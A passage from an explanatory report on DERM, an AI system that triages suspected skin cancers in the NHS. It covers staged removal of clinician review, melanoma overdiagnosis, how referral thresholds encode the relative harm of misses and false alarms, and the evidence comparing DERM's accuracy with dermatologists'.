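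The number of appointments is plausible. The region has about a sixth of England's population, so it should produce roughly 100,000 urgent referrals a year, and 27,000 is about a quarter of those. The estimate of hours saved is more doubtful because it assumes half an hour per appointment. At the company's own figure of 20 minutes for a face-to-face assessment, the saving would be 9,000 hours, and at 10 minutes for teledermatology it would be 4,500. These estimates are equivalent to between about three and nine full-time dermatologists, and even three would help a region short of specialists.

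### Loosening supervision in stages

NHS England lets a new site drop the second read "once there is local confidence" in how it runs DERM. It has published a toolkit with templates for new sites, and Skin Analytics says a rollout can now take a few weeks. NHS England's published response does not set a number of cases that a site must complete before doing so, or an error rate at which the reviewers would return.

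Utah has set more specific conditions for a much less dangerous task. On 5 October 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported that month. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

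Fixed stages like these are easy for outsiders to check, and they make it harder for a hospital under pressure to drop supervision early. But Utah's case numbers would be too small for melanoma. At the 99.5% accuracy in ruling out skin cancer that Skin Analytics reports, 500 all-clears would include two or three missed cancers. A service that missed twice as many would have about five, and chance could easily hide the difference. Five hundred cases are enough to show whether staff take usable photographs and whether letters reach the right people, which is much of what NHS England means by local confidence. Measuring missed cancers requires pooling results from all sites. Mistakes in treating acne also show up sooner, since a patient on the wrong cream notices within weeks, while a patient with a missed melanoma may notice nothing for a year.

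The weekly sample is the most useful part of Utah's scheme for the NHS to copy. If dermatologists spent five minutes reviewing each of a random tenth of DERM's all-clears across England, they would need about 1,600 hours a year, or the work of one full-time dermatologist. Reviewers miss cancers too, so the sample would not find every error. But it would probably show a sudden drop in performance, for instance after a software update or a change of camera, sooner than waiting for patients to come back would.

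### Whether the saved time reaches patients

The time saved also depends on how many discharged patients later join the routine list. Suppose DERM discharges 300 people whose photographs would each have taken a dermatologist 10 minutes to read, saving 50 hours. If 150 of them later need a 20-minute routine appointment that the dermatologist could have avoided by naming the condition and suggesting a treatment, those appointments use up all 50 hours. If 30 do, the saving is 40 hours. NICE has asked for the proportion of benign lesions redirected to non-urgent care, so the evidence from the three years should settle this.

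The hospitals' own figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. A clinician whose trust had used DERM on more than 12,000 patients reported 10% fewer biopsies and 13% fewer routine follow-up appointments, with 37% of cases suitable for discharge without a clinician's review. At another hospital, a clinician six months into a trial thought that biopsies had probably increased, because it is awkward to tell patients that nothing needs doing after the AI has classified their lesion as high risk. Staff told the Surrey and Unity Insights team that the change was "transformational", but the team found it difficult to say how much was due to DERM, because hospitals often introduced it together with teledermatology.

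An independent evaluation of the costs, summarised by NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research collaboration for Kent, Surrey and Sussex, found that DERM saved more dermatologist time than ordinary teledermatology. When the evaluators weighed costs against patients' health, DERM looked better at sites in Birmingham and Surrey, but at Bristol and at Chelsea and Westminster in London it cost more and had a worse effect on health. Dropping the second read improved the results slightly at every site. Inconsistent data left the study "broadly inconclusive", so it shows a modest advantage for autonomous use over reviewed use and provides little evidence on whether either is worth the money.

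The result for Chelsea and Westminster is awkward because the trust is one of the system's strongest advocates. The trust's *Chelsea and Westminster Hospital leads the way with autonomous AI technology* states its aim of freeing more than 30% of its urgent skin cancer appointments. In the BBC's *AI used for skin cancer checks at London hospital*, its chief medical officer, Roger Chinn, said the time saved would help dermatologists focus on urgent cases. A newer evaluation by the trust conflicts with the independent one. Skin Analytics' *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* (2026) lists it under the headline claim that the technology "frees up 62% more dermatologist capacity". Chelsea and Westminster has unusually long experience of teledermatology, so its results may not carry over to hospitals that are just starting.

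Growth in referrals will also reduce any saving. If DERM removes 30% of a hospital's urgent cases and referrals keep rising by 11% a year, the workload will return to its old level in about three and a half years. At the 20% growth reported by the clinician with 12,000 patients, it would take two years. Supporters can fairly say that the queue would be much longer without DERM, but a faster service may also encourage GPs to refer more people.

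### Learning on patients

One argument for conditional approval is that withholding DERM also harms patients. Skin Analytics asked NICE whether it was ethical to deny patients access indefinitely while researchers gathered more data, given how unequal the present service is. NHS England wanted the assessment to consider people harmed while waiting as well. Doctors also learn on patients, as when trainee dermatologists assess their first few hundred moles, and hospitals seldom record the trainees' misses as carefully as DERM's.

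The risk and the benefit may fall on different people. A patient whom DERM discharges gets an answer sooner, but the appointment this frees goes to somebody else. If DERM misses no more cancers than a dermatologist would, nobody is worse off and the arrangement is easy to defend. If it misses slightly more, some patients with melanoma are harmed so that people with psoriasis can be seen sooner, though the shorter waits may also bring someone on the routine list an earlier melanoma diagnosis. A total count of cancers found could justify that trade, but an individual who had the choice might reasonably refuse it.

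Learning also requires a comparison, which the rollout could make harder to get. NHS England told NICE that differences between hospitals already made comparative data "very difficult" to collect. If the 18 South East trusts started in a random order, those still waiting could be compared with those already using DERM. Once every trust has it, researchers will have to rely on earlier records, from when referrals were fewer and staffing was different. Skin Analytics is responsible for submitting the evidence, so NHS England's plan for an independent group to oversee the data is an important safeguard.

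A fair trial must also be able to end in a refusal. NICE's three years, counted from publication, end in May 2028, but the South East rollout continues until autumn 2029. NICE has told NHS bodies that, when they agree the length of contracts, they should bear in mind that its advice may change. In January 2026, NHS England opened discussions with suppliers ahead of a possible purchase (*AI tools that assess and triage skin lesions*, 2026). According to Skin Analytics' *NHS 10-Year Health Plan*, the government's 10-Year Health Plan envisages AI skin cancer pathways as standard care by 2028, the year in which NICE is due to look at the evidence.

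## The view that false alarms matter as much as missed cancers

Adewole Adamson, a dermatologist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks doctors already diagnose too many melanomas. With H. Gilbert Welch, a cancer researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, he has warned that AI could make this worse. Most of the argument over DERM is about cancers it might miss, but Adamson and Welch are more concerned about people diagnosed with lesions that would never have hurt them.

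People who hold this view worry about both false alarms and overdiagnosis. A dermatologist or a biopsy usually settles a false alarm within weeks. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real abnormality that would never have harmed the patient. A biopsy can't correct it, because the pathologist sees a melanoma and reports one. The patient then has surgery and years of check-ups, and probably believes that the diagnosis saved their life.

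People who hold this view accept that one missed melanoma is worse than one needless biopsy, but argue that false alarms and overdiagnoses are so much more common that their total harm can match the harm from misses. Welch, Adamson and a colleague argued in 2021 that the harms of routine skin cancer screening already outweigh any benefit, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Are primary care physicians overdiagnosing cutaneous melanoma?*

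### Diagnoses and deaths

If dangerous melanoma were becoming much more common, deaths should have risen along with diagnoses, unless treatment improved just as fast. Adamson told Undark (2021) that American deaths had stayed "stone-cold flat" for decades, until new drugs brought them down. That is true of White women, but *Estimating Overdiagnosis of Melanoma Using Trends Among Black and White Patients* (Adamson, Suarez and Welch, 2022) found that deaths among White men rose by almost half between 1975 and 2014, while diagnoses rose sixfold.

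To account for improvements in treatment, the three researchers looked at Black Americans, whose diagnoses had barely changed and whose deaths had fallen by about a quarter. They used that fall to measure how much care had improved. They estimated that without the improvement, deaths among White women would have risen by 60%, so they assumed that real disease had grown to 1.6 times its earlier level. Diagnoses had grown to four times their earlier level, so 1.6 of every 4 were real and about 60% were overdiagnoses. The estimate for White men was also 60%, with a range of 32% to 75%.

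The method's weak point is its use of Black patients as the comparison group. Melanoma in Black patients is rare, occurs more often on the palms and soles, and tends to be found later. If Black patients gained less from better care than White patients did, the method overstates overdiagnosis.

Adamson, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Ecological study estimating melanoma overdiagnosis in the USA*, avoided this problem by using the lifetime chance of a diagnosis. After adjustment for longer lives and changes in risk factors, it rose between 1975 and 2018 from 1 in 31 to 1 in 16 for White men and from 1 in 63 to 1 in 22 for White women. If the excess is overdiagnosis, it accounts for about half of the men's melanomas in 2018 and 65% of the women's, or 83,000 people in all. The estimated share for melanoma in situ was 85 to 89%. This method depends on how well the researchers measured changes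 in sun exposure. The other estimate has a different weakness, but the two roughly agree.

Cirillo (2025), in *Global epidemiological trends in the incidence and mortality for melanoma*, found a similar gap in England and Wales. From 1971 to 2014, diagnosis rates rose 5.5 times in women and 10.4 times in men, while death rates less than doubled. The comparison stopped in 2014 so that the new drugs would not distort it. Since deaths did rise, some of the increase in diagnoses probably reflected a real increase in melanoma.

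Published estimates of melanoma overdiagnosis run from 29% to 60%, and the methods behind them differ widely. *Trends in histological subtypes of cutaneous melanoma in the Netherlands* attributes this partly to the difficulty of finding an unscreened population. The exact share is therefore very uncertain, but the figures are hard to explain without considerable overdiagnosis.

### A diagnosis that depends on the pathologist

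Joann Elmore, an American doctor, once had a skin biopsy that received three interpretations, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma. The experience led to a study of 187 pathologists in ten US states, published as *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017). Each pathologist read 48 slides from a pool of 240, and the researchers compared the answers with a consensus of three specialists.

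Pathologists matched the consensus on 92% of ordinary moles and 72% of the thicker melanomas. They did much worse on the cases in between, matching it on 25% of moderately abnormal moles, 40% of severely abnormal moles and melanomas in situ, and 43% of the thinnest invasive melanomas. When they saw the same slides again at least eight months later, they repeated a diagnosis of severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ only 60% of the time.

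The researchers had chosen many difficult slides, so they reweighted the results to match ordinary practice. They estimated that a specialist panel would confirm 83% of diagnoses, downgrade 8% and upgrade 9%. On this evidence, pathologists underrate the severity of lesions about as often as they overrate it.

A newer German study found evidence in the opposite direction. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) sent slides of 792 suspicious lesions to eight experts. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions overall, but on only 10 of the 73 that the panel finally classed as melanoma in situ. One expert diagnosed in situ melanoma in 4.7% of the lesions and another in 18.6%. The panel rejected the hospitals' original diagnosis of invasive melanoma for 53 lesions and diagnosed it in 13 that the hospitals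 had classed differently.

The experts had one slide per lesion and none of the special stains that a laboratory can order, so some of the disagreement comes from the study's design. At the hospital that routinely used these stains and had a second pathologist check every melanoma, the panel disagreed with 5.7% of diagnoses, compared with 17 to 19% at the other large sites.

Pathologists could agree on every case and still overdiagnose, because a lesion can meet the textbook definition of melanoma and never spread. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes nearly 1,000 patients under 44 with melanomas that had barely entered the skin's second layer. None died of melanoma within seven years, which the article presents as direct evidence of overdiagnosis. But surgeons had presumably removed these tumours, and the result would be the same if surgery had cured every patient.

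### What a classifier learns from disputed labels

Classifiers learn from pathologists' diagnoses, including the disputed ones. Adamson and Welch raise this concern in the Miami Herald's *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*. A classifier can find subtle abnormalities very consistently, which leads to more biopsies. Pathologists then have to judge more borderline tissue, and they will call some of it cancer even though it would never have caused symptoms.

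Ordinary accuracy figures would not reveal that a pathologist had called a harmless lesion melanoma. If a classifier flags such a lesion, researchers count it as a cancer found and sensitivity goes up, and if it clears the lesion, they count a miss. In a medical journal article quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Physician viewpoint*, Adamson and Welch concluded that machine learning "cannot solve the gold-standard problem, but it could further expose it".

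They propose that a varied panel of pathologists should label each training image as unanimously cancer, unanimously not cancer, or disputed. A classifier could then learn to recognise the disputed cases, which doctors might treat more gently. Haggenmüller and colleagues have made their images and panel diagnoses available for non-commercial research, so researchers could now test the idea on melanoma. The practical difficulty is the size of the disputed group, because the experts disagree about thin melanomas, which are also the ones surgery treats most successfully.

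How far this applies depends on whose moles the software examines. DERM sorts lesions that a GP has already referred, so it should reduce biopsies if it works as intended. An app that prompts healthy people to photograph every mole is much closer to what Adamson and Welch fear. In *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ*, Greco, Di Guardo and colleagues (2026) think that AI and full-body photography have probably already increased diagnoses of early melanoma, but they don't estimate by how much.

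Overdiagnosis also makes DERM's mistakes harder to count. Two of the missed melanomas that trusts reported to NICE were in situ. If the American estimates apply in England, most such tumours would never have harmed anyone, but no one can tell whether these two would have.

### The value judgement in a threshold

A service that wants to weigh false alarms against misses has to do it through the threshold. Suppose a lesion has a probability p of being cancer. If the service refers the patient, there is a 1 − p chance that the referral was needless. If it discharges them, there is a chance p that it has missed a cancer. Referral is the better choice when

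p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm.

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

**p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)**

The harms of a missed cancer and a needless referral can be measured in any unit, because only their ratio matters. If a missed cancer is 200 times as bad as a needless referral, the service should refer anyone whose chance of cancer is above a threshold of 1 / (1 + 200), or about 0.5%.

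| A miss is this many times as bad as a false alarm | Refer above this probability of cancer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 200 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

Every referral threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a missed cancer and the harm of a needless referral, even if nobody chose it. A hospital that discharges people with a 2% chance of cancer is acting as though a miss were less than 50 times as bad as a needless referral.

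The ratio also determines whether false alarms or missed cancers do more harm in total. The invented service described earlier sorted 1,000 lesions, missed 2 cancers and raised 285 false alarms. At a ratio of 200, the 2 missed cancers do as much harm as 400 false alarms, which is more than the 285 false alarms did. At a ratio of 100, they do only as much harm as 200 false alarms, so the false alarms do more harm.

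Overdiagnosis lowers the ratio. If half of the cancers that a test misses would never have caused trouble, the average miss is half as bad, so the ratio falls from 200 to 100 and the threshold doubles to about 1%, which is still very cautious. Someone can accept most of what Adamson says about overdiagnosis and still want a service to refer lesions that are 98% likely to be harmless.

The formula needs a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. A score of 0.005 is useful here only if about 1 in 200 lesions with that score turn out to be cancer. Engineers have to check this on patients like those the service will see.

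### DermaSensor

DermaSensor is a handheld device that American regulators have authorised for doctors who are not dermatologists. The doctor touches its tip to the lesion five times, and the device measures how the skin scatters light. It gives a score from one to ten, with "Monitor" at the low end and "Investigate Further" at the high end.

Practical Dermatology's *The State of AI in Dermatology* reports that in the main trial the AI tool flagged 96.5% of skin cancers and cleared 20.7% of harmless lesions. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 lesions were cancers, the tool would catch about 48 of them and miss 2, while clearing about 197 harmless lesions and raising about 753 false alarms.

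The device's usefulness depends on what the doctor would have done without it. The trial included only lesions that doctors already wanted to biopsy. If the doctor would have biopsied all 1,000, the device spares about 110 people a biopsy for each cancer it misses. This is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 110 times as bad as a needless biopsy, so at a ratio of 200 it would be better to ignore the device and biopsy everyone. If 200 of the 1,000 lesions are cancers, the device spares only about 24 people per miss. Many of the missed cancers would be basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, so a ratio well below 200 may be reasonable for this mix.

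The device can also raise suspicion about lesions that a doctor would have left alone. In a study meant to mimic ordinary practice, the share of harmless lesions that primary care doctors correctly chose not to refer fell from 44.2% to 32.4% when they used it. With 950 harmless lesions, that is about 110 more needless referrals. If one missed cancer counts as much as 200 needless referrals, finding a single extra cancer would justify them.

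A dermatologist writing in Practical Dermatology expected either more referrals for benign lesions or more missed melanomas. Even among lesions with the most worrying scores, fewer than 40% were cancer. The dermatologist also noted that the trial left out crusted and ulcerated lesions, which are common forms of skin cancer, so the real figures could be worse.

### What a false alarm costs

Some false alarms end when a dermatologist looks at a photograph, after the patient has worried for a fortnight. Others lead to a biopsy, which means a local anaesthetic, stitches, a scar and a wait for the result. In the German study, dermatologists gave melanoma as their first diagnosis for 134 lesions in which the hospital's pathologist found none. Haggenmüller and colleagues call these biopsies avoidable, but that is clear only in hindsight.

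An overdiagnosis does much more harm. Surgeons usually cut again to remove at least 5 mm of normal skin around the scar for melanoma in situ, and at least 1 cm for thin invasive melanoma. Follow-up can last five years or a lifetime. Greco and colleagues report that people with melanoma in situ may be as anxious and afraid of recurrence as people with invasive disease, although their outlook is far better. They also cite an Australian estimate that about 20,000 overdiagnosed in situ melanomas in 2021 cost 18 million Australian dollars in the first year, or roughly 900 dollars each. Because the cost per patient is not large, fear and lifelong surveillance probably matter more than money.

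False alarms also lengthen the queue, which may be the strongest reason for the NHS to take them seriously. Suppose every needless referral takes an appointment from someone on the routine list, and for 1 in 500 of those people the delay is as bad as a missed cancer. If a missed cancer is otherwise counted as 200 times as bad as a false alarm, these delays make each false alarm 40% worse and raise the referral threshold from 0.5% to 0.7%. The 1 in 500 is a guess, but the example shows that a very cautious threshold can cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent.

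NICE lists anxiety and unnecessary procedures among the effects of too many false positives, but calls false negatives "a potentially greater safety concern".

### How people weigh the two errors

Researchers from five British universities asked more than 2,300 people in the UK, including GPs, patients and members of the public, about AI for detecting skin cancer in primary care. The study appeared in the *British Journal of Cancer* in September 2026, and the University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes it. It was a discrete choice experiment, in which participants chose between invented products that differed in accuracy, cost, where patients would use them, whether clinical guidelines recommended them, and the range of skin tones in the data behind them.

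This design makes people trade one feature against another. Someone who picks a tool that misses fewer cancers may have to accept a higher price, and researchers can use a statistical model of many such choices to work out how much each feature matters. All of the features influenced people's choices, but avoiding missed cancers mattered most to every group, and even more to GPs than to patients and the public. People also preferred a tool that a professional uses in a GP surgery to one they would use alone at home.

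A Cambridge doctoral thesis, *The application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to the triage of suspicious skin lesions* (2025), also reports a choice experiment with these groups. Participants again valued a low rate of missed cancers most, but a low rate of false alarms was important to them too. People interviewed for the thesis raised the risk that frequent false alarms would add to the work of an already strained health service.

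These results are strong evidence that people think a miss is worse than a false alarm, which Adamson and Welch would not dispute. But this ranking does not establish how much worse. Someone who would accept 20 false alarms to avoid one miss and someone who would accept 2,000 both rank misses as worse, but the formula gives a threshold of 4.8% for the first and 0.05% for the second. The University of Bristol does not list overdiagnosis among the features people compared, so participants may well have assumed that finding a cancer always helps the patient.

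### Whether early removal saves lives

Doctors who reject the overdiagnosis argument usually reason from the individual patient. One dermatologist, writing in Dermatology Times (2024) about Adamson's estimates, said that nobody can know before removing a melanoma whether it will spread. The writer thought most dermatologists would much rather remove one that would have stayed harmless than miss a dangerous one.

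The national figures don't rule out that early removal works. More sun exposure and an ageing population have probably contributed to the rise in diagnoses, as *Thin and in situ melanoma* argues, and early surgery may have kept deaths from rising too. In Denmark, diagnoses of melanoma in situ rose by 476% in men and 357% in women between 1999 and 2019 while deaths stayed level. The Danish researchers, quoted by AJMC, considered their findings compatible with overdiagnosis but thought earlier diagnosis and treatment might explain at least part of them. Cirillo replies that a real increase and better care would have to balance almost exactly, year after year, to keep deaths level. That is a good objection for Denmark but a weaker one for England, where deaths rose.

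Screening has produced less benefit than hoped. Greco and colleagues cite a large American programme that found more thin melanomas without any fall in thick ones, which suggests that most of the extra tumours were not the kind that kill. But the people in that programme were invited for a check. Patients on the NHS urgent pathway usually have a lesion that worried them or their GP, often because it was changing, and early removal is more likely to help them.

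Both sides can be right about melanoma in situ. If 85 to 89% of these tumours are overdiagnoses, surgeons remove between seven and nine to treat one that would have caused harm. But an 11 to 15% chance that a tumour is dangerous is far above a 0.5% threshold. Overdiagnosis is worse than a needless referral, so the ratio of harm from a miss to harm from a false alarm should be lower here. Even so, under the formula, leaving the tumours alone is better only if a miss is less than about six to eight times as bad as an overdiagnosis, and few patients would accept so low a ratio. Adamson's figures are therefore a better argument against checking healthy people's moles without a reason, and for gentler follow-up afterwards, than against removing a lesion that already looks like melanoma.

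### Who should set the threshold

The company that makes a classifier usually chooses the threshold, because it has to fix the software's settings before regulators assess it. Its incentives can push the threshold too far in either direction. Newspapers report a missed melanoma under the product's name, while the hospital and the patients deal with the false alarms, so the company has a reason to flag too many lesions. A company that sells its product by promising to free up appointments has a reason to flag too few, and so does the hospital, which wants shorter queues.

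Greco and colleagues suspect that the fear of being sued pushes pathologists towards more serious diagnoses. The Lown Institute's *Is overdiagnosis behind the increase in melanoma cases?* reports that Welch and his colleagues want pathologists to "accept an inherent misdiagnosis rate" and other doctors to be slower to biopsy. This advice is consistent with the rest of their view, but a doctor who follows it will sometimes miss a melanoma, and that patient is unlikely to be comforted that others avoided biopsies.

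Patients have the best claim to weigh harms to themselves, and their conclusions should differ. A missed melanoma could take decades off a 35-year-old's life. A slow-growing one may never harm a frail 88-year-old, but surgery and repeated hospital visits would. American guidelines allow creams or monitoring instead of surgery for some people with melanoma in situ and a limited life expectancy. However, a patient's choice can't account for the effect on other people waiting to be seen. Nor can a classifier adjust for each patient's circumstances if it uses the same threshold for everyone.

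It would probably be most sensible for a public body such as NICE to set a default ratio for how many needless referrals count as much as one missed cancer. It would first show patients the likely numbers of false alarms and overdiagnoses and ask for their views. Clinicians could depart from the default when a patient had good reason. The body would have to publish the ratio. If it were 200 needless referrals to one missed cancer, anyone could check whether the maker's threshold was near 0.5%, and a patient whose cancer the system missed could at least see what risk the health service had decided to accept.

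## Does AI miss more melanomas than doctors do?

On the evidence so far, DERM probably misses about as many melanomas as dermatologists do, but nobody has measured the difference well. The two studies that compared recent versions of DERM with dermatologists on the same patients analysed only 24 melanomas between them. Routine NHS use has produced data on far more melanomas, but there is no independent record of what a dermatologist would have decided in those cases. Skin Analytics paid for or helped to run most of the research.

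### Two studies with 24 melanomas

DERM-003 ran in dermatology clinics at four NHS trusts from June 2020 to February 2022. Marsden, Morgan and colleagues (2023) report in *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology* that staff photographed 611 suspicious lesions with three smartphones. A dermatologist examined each lesion in person without seeing DERM's results.

DERM-005 ran at Chelsea and Westminster from February 2020 to August 2021. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024) compared DERM's labels for 789 lesions with the decisions of consultants working from photographs. The consultants had pictures from medical photographers, the referral letter and the patient's history, while DERM had a smartphone image taken by a healthcare assistant.

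NICE's *Committee discussion* gives the results for all skin cancers combined. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how far chance could have shifted each figure.

| | Cancers flagged | Other lesions cleared |
|---|---|---|
| DERM-003: DERM | 96.0% (92.6 to 98.0) | 45.0% |
| DERM-003: dermatologists in person | 93.8% (90.0 to 96.3) | 77.4% |
| DERM-005: DERM | 94.0% (84.7 to 98.1) | 73.3% |
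| DERM-005: dermatologists from photographs | 97.0% (88.7 to 99.5) | 71.9% |

In DERM-003, DERM caught slightly more cancers than dermatologists did but raised more than twice as many false alarms. The study design probably exaggerated the gap in false alarms. Lesions entered the study only if a dermatologist found them suspicious, which left out many obviously harmless ones that DERM could have cleared. About a third of the lesions never had a biopsy, and for these the examining dermatologist's opinion counted as the correct diagnosis, so the dermatologist could not be marked wrong.

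Most of the cancers in both studies were basal cell carcinomas, so the table provides little evidence about melanoma. DERM-003 included 16 melanomas, and DERM flagged all of them. The dermatologists identified only 13 as melanoma, but they biopsied all 16, so none went undetected. DERM's results varied with the phone used. Its melanoma sensitivity was "above 93%" across the three phone models, which suggests it missed one of the 16 on at least one of them. When staff photographed the same lesion with two different iPhones, DERM gave the same label only 73% of the time. Skin Analytics now approves particular combinations of phone and lens.

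DERM-005 included eight melanomas. At the study's settings, DERM labelled one of them benign, which would have led to the patient's discharge. The dermatologist also mistook it for a damaged growth of blood vessels, but apparently still sent the patient to a clinic for basal cell carcinoma.

The researchers had set DERM's thresholds to match the 91.46% sensitivity that earlier studies suggested for doctors. The dermatologists in this study caught 97.0% of cancers, against 91.0% for DERM. The researchers then ran the images again with the thresholds hospitals were using at the time. DERM's sensitivity rose to 94.0%, and it flagged all eight melanomas. NICE quotes the 94.0%, which is more relevant to patients, but the researchers added that analysis afterwards.

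The remaining gap of three percentage points amounts to two basal cell carcinomas, because DERM missed four and the dermatologists sent two to a routine appointment. Even that gap may not be real, because the dermatologists discharged 35 lesions that DERM would have flagged as cancer at its live settings, and nobody followed them up. If two of the 35 were cancers, DERM and the dermatologists would have tied at 94.2%.

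Catching all eight melanomas is also weak evidence that DERM is good at finding melanoma, because a system that missed a quarter of all melanomas would still catch eight in a row one time in ten.

NICE noted that neither study tested whether DERM and dermatologists were equally sensitive. For such a test, researchers decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then recruit enough patients to rule it out. The committee relied instead on the overlap between the confidence intervals and accurately concluded that there was "no evidence to suggest that DERM is less sensitive". But the resolution panel that led NICE to reverse its draft listed, among the committee's findings, that DERM "would not miss more cancers" than a dermatologist, a claim that neither study was large enough to support.

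Skin Analytics sponsored and funded DERM-003 as part of a government-backed innovation project, and helped design and analyse it. Company staff also helped design, analyse and write up DERM-005. Both papers report results unfavourable to the company. For example, DERM-003 missed both of its main targets, which concerned squamous and basal cell carcinoma.

### How many melanomas dermatologists miss

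Estimates of the share of melanomas that dermatologists recognise vary widely. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, cite a pooled analysis of 100 studies in which experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy recognised 85.7% of melanomas, inexperienced ones 78.0%, and primary care doctors 49.5%. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, pooled only prospective studies, in which researchers collect cases as patients arrive. Dermatologists in those studies recognised 78.6% of melanomas overall, and individual results ranged from 41.8% to 96.6%.

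Sensitivity varies even more among doctors working from photographs, from 6.8% to 100% across the studies in *Teledermatology vs. Face-to-Face Dermatology for the Diagnosis of Melanoma*. *Teledermatology*, an overview of earlier reviews, gives a more reassuring result, with fewer than 7% of skin cancers missed, but that figure comes from four studies.

A system that flags 97% of melanomas looks much better than a dermatologist when compared with most of these figures, but many of the studies score doctors on the diagnosis they wrote down. A doctor who writes "probably a mole" may still remove it. DERM also labels lesions cautiously, so it is more likely to report melanoma than a doctor who has to name the single most likely diagnosis. It would be fairer to compare how many patients with melanoma the system and the doctor would each send home.

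NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), written by the consultancy Edge Health, analysed 33,693 lesions that DERM assessed between April 2022 and January 2024. It found 106 lesions that DERM had labelled melanoma and a hospital dermatologist had thought harmless from the photographs, and counted them as extra melanomas that DERM had recognised. But the dermatologists had still sent 91 of them for urgent review and 11 to routine care. They had marked only 4 for discharge, and all 106 eventually had a biopsy. DERM's label may have made the doctors more cautious, so the figures can't show what they would have done without it.

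Nine of the 11 studies that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues reviewed included only lesions that were pigmented, mole-like or already suspected of being melanoma. These lesions are probably harder to judge than typical GP referrals, so dermatologists may do better in a normal clinic than the pooled figures suggest.

The DERM-005 team credited its dermatologists' good results to Chelsea and Westminster's long experience with teledermatology, so DERM might compare better with dermatologists at less experienced hospitals.

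### DERM's record in routine use

The largest dataset comes from the company's own monitoring. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, covers December 2023 to November 2025, when DERM assessed 116,419 lesions at 31 NHS services. DERM identified 96.9% of the 1,889 confirmed melanomas and missed about 58. It identified 98.1% of the 1,041 invasive melanomas and missed about 20. The other 38 or so missed melanomas were in situ, and the overdiagnosis estimates suggest that most of those would never have caused harm. DERM also missed about 44 of 2,334 squamous cell carcinomas.

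These results beat Skin Analytics' targets of at least 95% sensitivity for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and 90% for basal cell carcinoma. The company publishes the results on its website, which many makers of medical software don't do, but everyone who wrote the analysis works for the company.

In the older data in NHS England's report, DERM failed to label 59 of 835 melanomas as melanoma. It gave 19 of these another suspicious label, so a dermatologist would still have seen them. It called the other 40 benign, a miss rate of 4.8%, or about 1 in 21. The newer figure of 3.1% may reflect better software, but McLauchlan and colleagues do not say whether they count a melanoma with the wrong suspicious label as a miss, so the two rates may not measure the same thing.

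Birmingham had 23 of the 40 melanomas that DERM called benign, but only about a third of the lesions. Edge Health could not explain this, though it noted that Birmingham is a specialist referral centre, which might receive more difficult cases. DERM can therefore do noticeably worse at one hospital than it does on average nationally. Edge Health also gives a sensitivity of 95.8% for invasive melanoma alone, but this figure is probably wrong because its calculation uses the same 776 detected melanomas as the one that includes in situ disease.

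In the newer data, 26,183 lesions (22.5%) had no confirmed outcome. Some of these patients may have been waiting for a biopsy, and hospitals may not have shared results for others. If 1 in 500 of these lesions was a melanoma that DERM had cleared, there would be about 52 more misses, and sensitivity would fall from 96.9% to about 94%. The 1 in 500 is a guess, but it shows that even a low rate of misses among these lesions could change the result.

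DERM seems to struggle to clear many of the harmless lesions that worry doctors. It cleared 87.1% of the harmless lesions that dermatologists had judged by eye, but only 23.7% of those they had biopsied. This caution protects patients with melanoma, but it also means that most of the lesions DERM clears easily are ones a dermatologist would have cleared too.

### The trouble with a 99.9% all-clear

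Supporters of DERM most often quote its negative predictive value (how often an all-clear is right), which Skin Analytics puts at 99.9% for melanoma. One respondent told NICE that the company had proven "99.85% accuracy for non malignant lesion detection".

Suppose that 10,000 lesions include 200 melanomas, and a test clears 70% of the other 9,800, or 6,860 lesions. If it catches 95% of the melanomas, it misses 10. Its negative predictive value is 6,860 out of 6,870, or 99.85%. The other rows in the table show the same calculation for worse tests.

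| Melanomas caught | Melanomas missed | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 99.85% |
| 90% | 20 | 99.71% |
| 80% | 40 | 99.42% |
| 50% | 100 | 98.56% |
| None (everyone discharged) | 200 | 98.00% |

A test that misses half of all melanomas still scores above 98.5%. Harmless lesions are so common that they swamp the misses.

This measure depends on how common melanoma is, so Edge Health tried to correct for that by choosing studies of dermatologists in which a similarly small share of lesions were melanomas. Dermatologists scored 98.9% and DERM 99.8%. Edge Health concluded that DERM was "at least as good" and proposed 99% as a sensible safety standard for AI. In the example above, a test could miss 69 of the 200 melanomas, more than a third, and still meet that standard.

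The 98.9% for dermatologists is also uncertain. It comes from two studies with a total of 47 melanomas, 13 of which the dermatologists missed. The larger study took place at an American veterans' clinic and included only lesions that doctors had biopsied. DERM's figure includes thousands of lesions that nobody biopsied because they looked harmless, and these are the easiest to clear. Dermatologists would probably have scored higher on DERM's patients than they did on the veterans.

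Sensitivity is a better basis for comparison because it doesn't depend on how many of the lesions assessed are harmless. Edge Health put dermatologists' sensitivity for melanoma at 86.8% in person and 92.2% from photographs, against 92.9% for DERM when only a melanoma label counted as correct. The confidence interval for photographs was 87.3% to 97.0%, so DERM could be a little better or a little worse than dermatologists at assessing photographs, the job it is meant to take over.

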